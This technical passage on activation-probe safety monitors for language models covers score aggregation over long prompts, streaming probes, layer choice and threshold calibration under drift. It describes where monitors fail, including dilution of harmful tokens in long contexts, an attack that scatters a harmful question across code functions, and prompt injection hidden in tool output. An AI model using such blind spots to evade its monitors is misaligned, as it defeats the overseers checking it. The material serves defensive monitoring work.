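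An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens account for about 94% of the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because harmful content can be a tiny fraction of a long input. They trained an ordinary mean probe and used the moving average only to score new text. With mean scoring, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. With the moving average, the same probe's performance fell between those of classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of that computation.

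Their version first maps each token's score to a value between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of any one token. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, so one extreme token can have a larger effect.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. A small neural network first turns each activation into a vector yₜ. One learned vector, q, then determines the token's weight and another, v, determines its score:

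S = Σ exp(q · yₜ)(v · yₜ) / Σ exp(q · yₜ)

The probe can have several "heads", each with its own q and v, and adds up their results. It doesn't need to revisit earlier tokens as the text grows. For each head, the system stores the current average A and the sum of the weights Z, and updates them with each new token:

Z′ = Z + exp(q · y)

A′ = A + (exp(q · y) / Z′)(v · y − A)

Attention still dilutes the harmful tokens in long prompts. For the 20 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight in the 100,000-token prompt, their value of q · y must exceed that of the other tokens by ln(99,980 / 20), or about 8.5, compared with 1.4 in the 100-token prompt. Training on short prompts therefore does little to make the probe learn the much larger gap that long prompts require.

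MultiMax, one of the new designs from Kramár and colleagues, takes the highest score for each head h and adds them up:

S = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Adding harmless text can never lower this score. But each head can pick a different token, so suspicious words from unrelated parts of a document can together trigger an alarm.

The maximum of rolling means looks for a suspicious passage instead of a suspicious token. Kramár and colleagues combine it with attention by computing a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and taking the highest. For one head,

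Rₜ = Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

S = maxₜ Rₜ

The next table applies each rule to made-up scores. Ordinary tokens score −1 and suspicious ones score +5. For rules that use attention, q · y is 5 for suspicious tokens and 0 for the rest. The 20 suspicious tokens are consecutive, and every rule has a single head.

| Rule | 20 suspicious tokens in 100 | 20 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
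|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 4.84 | −0.83 | −0.99 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling mean, equal weights | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |
| Rolling mean, attention weights | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.66 |

If a single suspicious token is usually a stray keyword, a good rule should score above zero in the first two columns and below zero in the third. Only the rolling mean with equal weights does this here. But it would fail if the 20 tokens were far apart, because each window would contain at most one of them and score −0.40. Attention weights help with scattered evidence but let one token dominate its window.

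The mean can be the better choice on short texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention probes, the mean, and an average weighted by the scores did best. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means were generally worse, and the last token alone was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The two maximum-based rules came close to the best on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify high stakes.

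### Long prompts in the Gemini experiments

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only activations on the user's input from one layer in the middle of the model. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, 3,175 examples in all, and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by adding code from several software repositories to a short request. They put each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

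For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the thresholds on validation data, using a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
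| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% |

The designs look fairly similar on short attacks, but on long prompts the mean and plain attention probes miss nearly all attacks, as the dilution argument predicts. Kramár and colleagues write that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but in their results the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 87.88% of the attacks.

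MultiMax instead raises too many false alarms on long prompts. The 20-head version caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, partly because a threshold that suits the highest score in a short prompt is too low for the highest score among 900,000 tokens. When the researchers chose thresholds with less weight on missed attacks, the same design missed 0.87% of long attacks and flagged 23.40% of harmless long prompts, which is much better but still far too many. The mean probe missed every long attack at its new threshold.

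The researchers selected the rolling attention probe for further work. Scoring it with MultiMax gave a slightly lower overall error but much more variation between training runs. The rolling probe missed 26.25% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, compared with 5.41% for the moving-average probe. But the moving-average probe also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11.48% for the rolling probe.

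Training the attention probe on long prompts as well solved most of its problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to build a system to move data in and out. If each token had 4,096 two-byte numbers, one layer would produce about 8 gigabytes of activations for a million-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The search started from an attention probe and found a version of MultiMax early on. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. This result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts, because the scores that guided the search included some results on long ones.

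Plain attention is still a reasonable design for short inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that it did about as well as any other probe on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source.

The long prompts in these tests also suit rules that look for a short passage, because each request is in one place, but an attacker could spread it out. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that scatters pieces of a harmful question across functions in a codebase and asks the model to put them together. A ten-token window would contain only one piece, although the activations of later tokens might reflect the combined meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model begins to reply, because the reply reassembles the pieces, but a probe that reads only the input can't use the reply.

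### Training a probe for unfinished text

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that gives a new score after each token, so that it could monitor replies as well as prompts. Their training labels describe only whole exchanges, and the simplest approach, giving every token the label of its exchange, mislabels the harmless opening of an exchange that later becomes harmful.

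Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text even if only one later turns harmful. Activations can't depend on later tokens, so the probe receives identical inputs but opposite labels for the shared opening. Ordinary training would push it towards predicting a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first averaged the probe's raw score z over the last 16 tokens, so that one high-scoring token has less influence:

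z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They then gave more weight to the positions where this average was high:

loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score to a probability, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

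If an exchange has 90 positions where the average is −3, followed by 10 where it is +3, the last 10 positions receive 98% of the weight.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | 0.35 | 2.98 |

Low scores in the opening of a harmful exchange now carry almost no penalty, while a burst of high scores in a harmless exchange carries a large one. This asymmetry suits a live monitor, because a single flag can stop the rest of the reply.

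When the probe runs on new text, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average. This requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. They didn't try the moving average during training.

They tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each probe's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest probability so far and a version that shifted gradually towards that loss during training. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

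These comparisons use a fixed set of attacks cut to at most 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about prompts as long as those in the Gemini tests. They may also understate the harm that gets through, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful.

### How many layers to read

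The probe worked best when it used activations from all layers, joined into one long vector. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded with this setup, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. Even with every layer, the probe adds very little computation while the model runs.

Training is less convenient. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which works well for one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that recomputing activations during training was faster than moving saved ones.

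A detector that chooses its layers may need only a few. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to select layers for each token of a reply. On Qwen3-8B, the F1 score for spotting unsafe replies token by token was 91.87% with one layer, 93.57% with four and 93.23% with nine. Both studies suggest that one layer is too few, but they differ on how quickly adding layers stops helping, perhaps because Wei and colleagues choose new layers for each token and use a more complex detector.

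A probe's performance can also depend on which activations it reads from each layer. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. At least one of these outputs beat the residual stream in every test. For requests about chemical weapons, feed-forward outputs did best in all three models, by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. They measured performance using log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to results at low false-positive rates.

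### Isolated keywords and better labels

He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, also found that the softmax-weighted probe still raised false alarms when biologists used sensitive terms in harmless conversations. They attribute these false alarms to the weighting, which can let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their alternative keeps the 16-token windows but trains on the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows. They also add a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows in a harmless exchange vary widely.

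On the chemical-weapons data with Llama-3.1-8B, log-space AUROC was 78.93% for the softmax-weighted probe, 80.96% with the eight-window average, and 81.68% with both the average and the penalty. This gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. Average scores also improved on the other two models.

A single token can raise all eight of the averaged windows, because the windows move forward one token at a time and each token appears in 16 of them. If ordinary tokens scored −1 and one keyword scored 50, all 16 windows containing the keyword would average 2.19, and so the top eight would also average 2.19. The method may still favour sustained evidence in practice, but its formula doesn't require the windows to be far apart. He and colleagues also report that long, harmless conversations between experts still cause false alarms.

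Wei and colleagues tackle the labels instead. They begin by labelling every token in a harmful reply as harmful. After each pass through the training data, they look at where the detector's own estimate of risk rises and use those rises to set softer targets for the next pass:

target = β + (1 − β) × (share of the total rise that has occurred so far)

As training continues, they reduce β from 1 to 0. If the estimated risk at four tokens were 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the shares would be 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. With β at 0.25, the targets would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.63 and 1. Harmless replies keep a target of 0 throughout.

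Replacing the original labels with refined targets reduced the number of harmless replies the detector wrongly flagged from 137 to 38, but increased the number of harmful replies it missed from 10 to 31. Total errors fell by more than half, though the rise in misses suggests that the detector also became more cautious about flagging. The wrong labels had caused most of their errors before the last token, since the F1 score based only on that token rose just from 92.66% to 93.67%, while the score based on flags at any token rose from 87.68% to 93.57%.

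Another solution is to label individual tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies labelled this way, and a monitor trained on it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tested that monitor and another trained on token labels on 300 replies in which people had marked where unsafe content began. Both monitors tended to intervene before that point, which the study attributes partly to keywords. But all 300 replies became unsafe, so some of the early alarms may have been correct predictions. Harmless replies with similar openings would be a better test of whether the monitors were reacting to keywords.

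### How soon the score rises

A live monitor has to cross its threshold in time to intervene, and AUROC for whole replies doesn't measure this. In De Negri and colleagues' study of repetition loops, a rule that fires only when a reply hits its length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models. That rule is useless for stopping a loop, because the reply has already reached its maximum length when the rule fires.

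Their probes on unmodified activations also had AUROCs above 0.99, but the timing of their alarms was very different:

| Model | First alarm came before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The choice of layer affected how early the monitor detected failures, even where it hardly affected AUROC. On Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the worst. Choosing a layer by AUROC alone could therefore produce a monitor that detects failures too late to prevent them. These results are for repetition, and warning signs of harmful content may appear earlier or later.

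Smoothing adds to the delay. Suppose token scores jump from −1 to +5 and the threshold is 2. A 16-token average needs nine high tokens to exceed the threshold, while an exponential moving average with α = 0.5 needs only two. The 16-token average is less likely to react to a stray keyword, but it lets more of a harmful reply through.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures this delay for monitors that detect when a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a linear probe that scored each token separately took 31 tokens to raise an alarm, while a learned version of CUSUM, a method that adds up evidence over time, took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught. A nonlinear probe that did not use earlier scores took 18 tokens. Adding up evidence therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the total improvement, and most of the rest came from scoring each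 token better.

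## Setting the threshold

Harmful requests are rare in most traffic, so a trigger with a low false-positive rate can still raise many more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the trigger has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It will flag 80 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct. That share depends heavily on how common harmful requests are:

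| Harmful requests | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008% for half the flags to be correct. Whether 1,000 false alarms per million requests is too many depends on what the trigger does. A trigger that only sends exchanges to a stronger check can use a looser threshold than one that refuses them outright.

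### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic. Suppose every prompt from one type of attack got the same score, higher than 94% of harmless prompts. The AUROC would be 0.94. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of these attacks, while one that flagged 7% would catch them all.

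*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals against 12 types of jailbreak. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples at each layer. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for a jailbreak that uses adversarial suffixes. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the 12 types, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

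*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The probe had to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in tool output it had just read. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction in at least one of ten attempts.

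The probe with the highest AUROC can therefore be the wrong choice. In another experiment, Gao trained a probe to rank examples well only where the false-positive rate was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced recall.

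### Cutting at a quantile

The standard procedure fixes the false-positive rate first and accepts whatever recall results:

1. Collect a large pool of harmless texts that resemble live traffic and played no part in training the detector.
2. Run them through the protected model with its live chat template, and compute one final score for each complete text.
3. Sort the scores.
4. Place the threshold so that the chosen share of the pool scores above it. For 0.1% of 10,000 texts, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, which leaves ten above it.
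5. Freeze the threshold. Then measure recall on harmful examples, and check the false-positive rate on a second harmless pool.

Karne followed this procedure with 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat and a target of 1%, then repeated the analysis with a threshold set using another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The pool has to be free of harmful requests, but public chat logs contain some. If ten of the 10,000 prompts were harmful and had the highest scores, a 0.1% cut would land just below them. The trigger would then flag almost no harmless requests, but it would miss harmful ones that a lower threshold would catch. At such strict settings only a few prompts lie near the threshold, so the builder can read them all and remove the harmful ones.

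The procedure also allows a fair comparison of monitors. Latent Guard's built-in threshold of zero doesn't correspond to any particular false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues point out that any monitor can catch more harmful requests if it flags more requests overall, so a comparison at each monitor's own threshold confuses how well it ranks requests with how readily it flags them. They set every monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the protected model refused.

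### How precise the cut is

Only ten prompts score above a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate on 10,000 benign prompts, and another sample of 10,000 would give a different threshold. If the prompts are independent and the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. For the 11th highest of 10,000 scores, the 95% range is 0.055% to 0.18%, or roughly half to nearly double the target.

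| Harmless pool | Prompts above a 0.1% cut | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.055% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The relative error in the estimated flag rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of prompts above the threshold. Flagging 1% of 10,000 prompts therefore gives about the same relative error as flagging 0.1% of 100,000. If many prompts come from the same few users, the error is larger than this formula gives.

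A builder who needs to keep the true rate below a limit can use the same distribution to choose a stricter threshold. Gao picks the lowest threshold for which the true rate is below the limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1% and a pool of 10,000, that threshold is the fifth-highest score, so the trigger flags four prompts in the pool instead of ten.

The pool also has a minimum size. To support any threshold at all with confidence 1 − δ and a limit of α, the number of harmless examples must satisfy

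m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, setting a threshold requires 59 independent harmless examples for a false-alarm limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so no threshold could be set and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reported this instead of counting the absence of false alarms as a success.

Conformal prediction is a related family of methods. Its simplest version, split conformal, ranks the scores of n harmless inputs from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For 10,000 scores and α = 0.1%, this is position 9,991, the tenth highest. The expected false-positive rate is then at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

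This guarantee requires the new harmless texts to be exchangeable with those in the pool, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. It also holds only on average over possible pools, so the threshold from one particular pool may well give a false-positive rate above the target. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability for the pool the builder has. It returns no threshold when the data can't support one.

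*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compared conformal thresholds with Learn-then-Test on probes that predict when a robot-control model will fail. A conformal threshold met its false-positive target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Learn-then-Test met its targets in far more runs, but returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. Neither method's guarantee covers new tasks, because data from those tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

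### Four rules compared

Fixing the false-positive rate is one of four common ways to choose a threshold. Each makes sense under different conditions:

| Rule | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Highest F1 on balanced data | About half of live requests are harmful |
| Probability above 0.5 | The probabilities are accurate for live traffic, and a miss costs the same as a false alarm |
| Fixed false-positive rate on public chat logs | Harmless live traffic resembles the logs |
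| Lowest weighted error | The weights reflect real costs and how common harm is, and the validation data resemble live traffic |

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score, as CAST's grid search does, can give a very poor threshold for real traffic. Suppose threshold A has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, while threshold B has 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. On balanced data, A has an F1 of 0.95 and B has 0.82, so A would be chosen. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the F1 scores drop to 0.004 for A and 0.12 for B. Per million requests, A would catch 25 more harmful ones than B but also raise about 49,000 more false alarms.

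### Why a probability of 0.5 misleads

Many probes convert their score to a probability, and it seems natural to act when harm is more likely than not. But a probe learns how common harm is from its training set. If half the training examples were harmful and one live request in 10,000 is, the probability needs a correction:

corrected odds = reported odds × (live odds of harm / training odds of harm)

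A reported probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1 and the live odds are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. For the corrected probability to exceed 50%, the probe would have to report more than 99.99%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same correction as a constant shift in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If π is the share of harmful requests, the corrected log-odds are

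z′ = z + ln(π_live / (1 − π_live)) − ln(π_train / (1 − π_train))

In the example, the shift is −9.21. It is the same for every request, so the ranking doesn't change and the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. The correction is valid only if harmful and harmless requests each resemble their counterparts in training and only their proportions have changed.

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to raise a false alarm, so it may not be 0.5 even when the probabilities are accurate. If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, expected harm is lowest when the monitor flags every request whose probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + C). With C = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.1%, so the request with a corrected probability of 1% would be worth flagging after all.

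A probe's probabilities can also be very inaccurate on unfamiliar data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested probes that judge whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Their calibration error, the average gap between the reported probability and how often the probe was right, was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data, but reached 0.81 for one probe on an outside benchmark. The activations still contained the information that probe needed, since replacing its old threshold with one chosen on the new data raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%.

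Temperature scaling, a common fix, would not have helped because it divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which makes probabilities more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5. Choosing the new threshold required labelled examples from the new benchmark.

### Gemini's weighted error

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates:

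weighted error = Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks have a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard harmless cases, such as questions about a historical security breach, have a weight of 2. The researchers wanted the probes to almost never flag ordinary prompts but accepted occasional false alarms on hard cases.

The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the reported test scores but not the thresholds, which depended only on the ratio of 50 to 5. Under that ratio, the threshold should rise if this adds fewer than 10 percentage points of misses for each point of false alarms it removes.

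It may look as though these weights treat a false alarm as worse than a missed attack, but they apply to rates, and harmless requests are much more numerous. If a share π of requests is harmful, the expected cost per request is

(1 − π) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm + π × miss rate × cost of a miss

For this to match weights of 50 and 5, a miss must be (5/50) × (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the fraction of requests that are harmful. That ratio is about 1,000 if one request in 10,000 is harmful, but only about 10 if one in 100 is, so an operator who copies these weights should first estimate how common harmful requests are.

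The researchers had originally given misses a weight of 1. Suppose one threshold produced 0.3% false alarms and 10% misses, and another 0.1% and 18%. With weights of 50 and 1, the weighted sums are 25 and 23, so the stricter threshold wins. With 50 and 5 they are 65 and 95, and the looser one wins. The results for the rolling attention probe, the design that the researchers selected, changed in the same way:

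| Weight on misses | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, hard short prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.01% | 16.71% | 9.96% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Some of the difference may come from the probe itself, because the researchers used the same weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs. They also tried hard limits on false-positive rates but found the results confusing, since a tiny change in a rate could push a probe over the limit. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) does use limits, picking the lowest threshold that keeps two kinds of false alarm below separate limits.

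### Several conditions and several thresholds

If a trigger fires when any one of several conditions holds, false alarms from the separate conditions add up, as they do across the windows of a long text. Ten conditions with false-positive rates of 1% each would together flag about 9.6% of harmless requests if their errors were independent, and at most 10% even if they were not. A builder who wants an overall rate of at most 1% can therefore set each condition's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though this usually reduces each condition's recall.

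Adding conditions may not be worth that loss. Karne paired monitors so that either one could flag a prompt. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair flagged 1.8% of them. It missed fewer harmful requests than the best single monitor did at 1%, but partly because it raised more false alarms. When every pair was limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts overall, none beat the best single monitor.

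Scores from different sources need separate thresholds when they aren't comparable. Activations differ from layer to layer, so a threshold chosen at layer 12 can't be assumed to work at layer 20. The same can be true of requests and replies. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold for requests and another for the model's replies, so that each flagged the same share of harmless passages. They then moved both up or down by the same amount until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions. They used whole sessions for this step because a single false flag can interrupt a session.

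A single threshold can also produce very different false-positive rates for different groups of users. If 90% of a product's harmless requests are in English and have a false-positive rate of 0.05%, while the rest are in other languages and have a rate of 1%, the overall rate is only 0.145%, but harmless requests in other languages are 20 times as likely to trigger a false alarm. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, although this was based on only two false alarms.

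Separate thresholds for each language or product can even out these rates, but each group then needs its own pool of harmless examples, with at least 2,995 for a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence. Attackers can also choose which language to use, and attacks may get through more easily in a language whose threshold is higher because its harmless prompts score higher.

### When live traffic differs from the pool

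Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when the pool used to set the threshold doesn't resemble live traffic. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. Depending on the model, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, and a linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. With only 200 prompts, chance could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most of the results were above that. On WildChat, the same thresholds also produced more than 5% false alarms for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

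Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought false-positive rates close to 5%, but the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of its earlier detection rate had depended on flagging too many harmless prompts. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, which supports using real chat logs for the pool.

A threshold set on real logs can still miss its target rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that two systems of text classifiers, which Anthropic set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The classifier from Alfano and colleagues, set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions, flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity requests, and only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. With the same threshold, an operator whose customers mostly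 write software would see a much lower rate than one whose customers test network security.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found a larger gap for models that read images as well as text. Thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one dataset flagged an average of about 35% of harmless examples from another. Resetting the thresholds on the second dataset brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but average recall was then only 13% for one model and 7% for the other, too low for the detectors to be useful.

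A statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't protect against differences between the calibration cases and the test cases. In Gao's experiment with malicious instructions, the threshold was chosen to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%, and the upper confidence bound on that rate was 8.9%. The monitor nevertheless raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. A result at least that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, so the distributions probably differed.

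### What moves a threshold after release

Updating the protected model changes the activations that the detector reads, even if traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a later version. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

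In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in which the models read raw text. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both update type and input format, so the study can't show which caused the difference.

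AUROC can fail to reflect such a large change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, the order stays the same, but the old threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts. A wider spread also raises this rate, to 2.6% if the standard deviation becomes 1.2 and the mean stays at 0.

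Fine-tuning can also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and then applied 12 kinds of update without changing the probes. The updates included fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights with less precision. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the comparisons involving fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 0.8% to 3.3% of those involving quantisation alone. Duan didn't measure the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so the small effect of quantisation on AUROC doesn't prove that the old threshold still works.

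A new chat template can change a monitor's scores even if the model's weights stay the same. A monitor that reads the last template token may end up reading a different token, and the template also affects activations later in the reply.

Longer prompts can raise or lower the false-positive rate, depending on how the system combines token scores, as the Gemini experiments showed.

| Change | Typical effect | Where it shows |
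|---|---|---|
| New weights or fine-tuning | Harmless scores shift or spread out, and the ranking may get worse | Stored harmless and harmful prompts, scored again |
| Quantisation | Usually little effect on the ranking | The same |
| New chat template | Activations change at the tokens the monitor reads | The same |
| Longer prompts | Maxima rise and averages move towards harmless values | Flag rate by prompt length |
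| New users or products | The mix of harmless requests changes | Flag rate by product or language |
| New types of attack | Harmful requests score lower | Tests with recent attacks |

When harmful requests are rare, almost all flags are false, so the overall flag rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. At a million requests a day and a flag rate of 0.1%, a monitor would produce about 1,000 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. A rise to 1,200 would therefore be noticeable within a day. It could come from a higher false-positive rate or a wave of real attacks, and someone would have to read a sample of the flagged requests to tell which.

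New attacks are hard to notice because the monitor doesn't flag the requests it misses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of text detectors, cites research in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved. An operator can overlook such a rise even while tracking the false-positive rate closely.

### Setting it again

After a change to the model, the simplest way to correct the threshold is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new version and set the threshold at the same quantile of their scores as before, which requires no new labels. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Stored prompts don't reflect changes in traffic, so the operator also needs to add recent ones.

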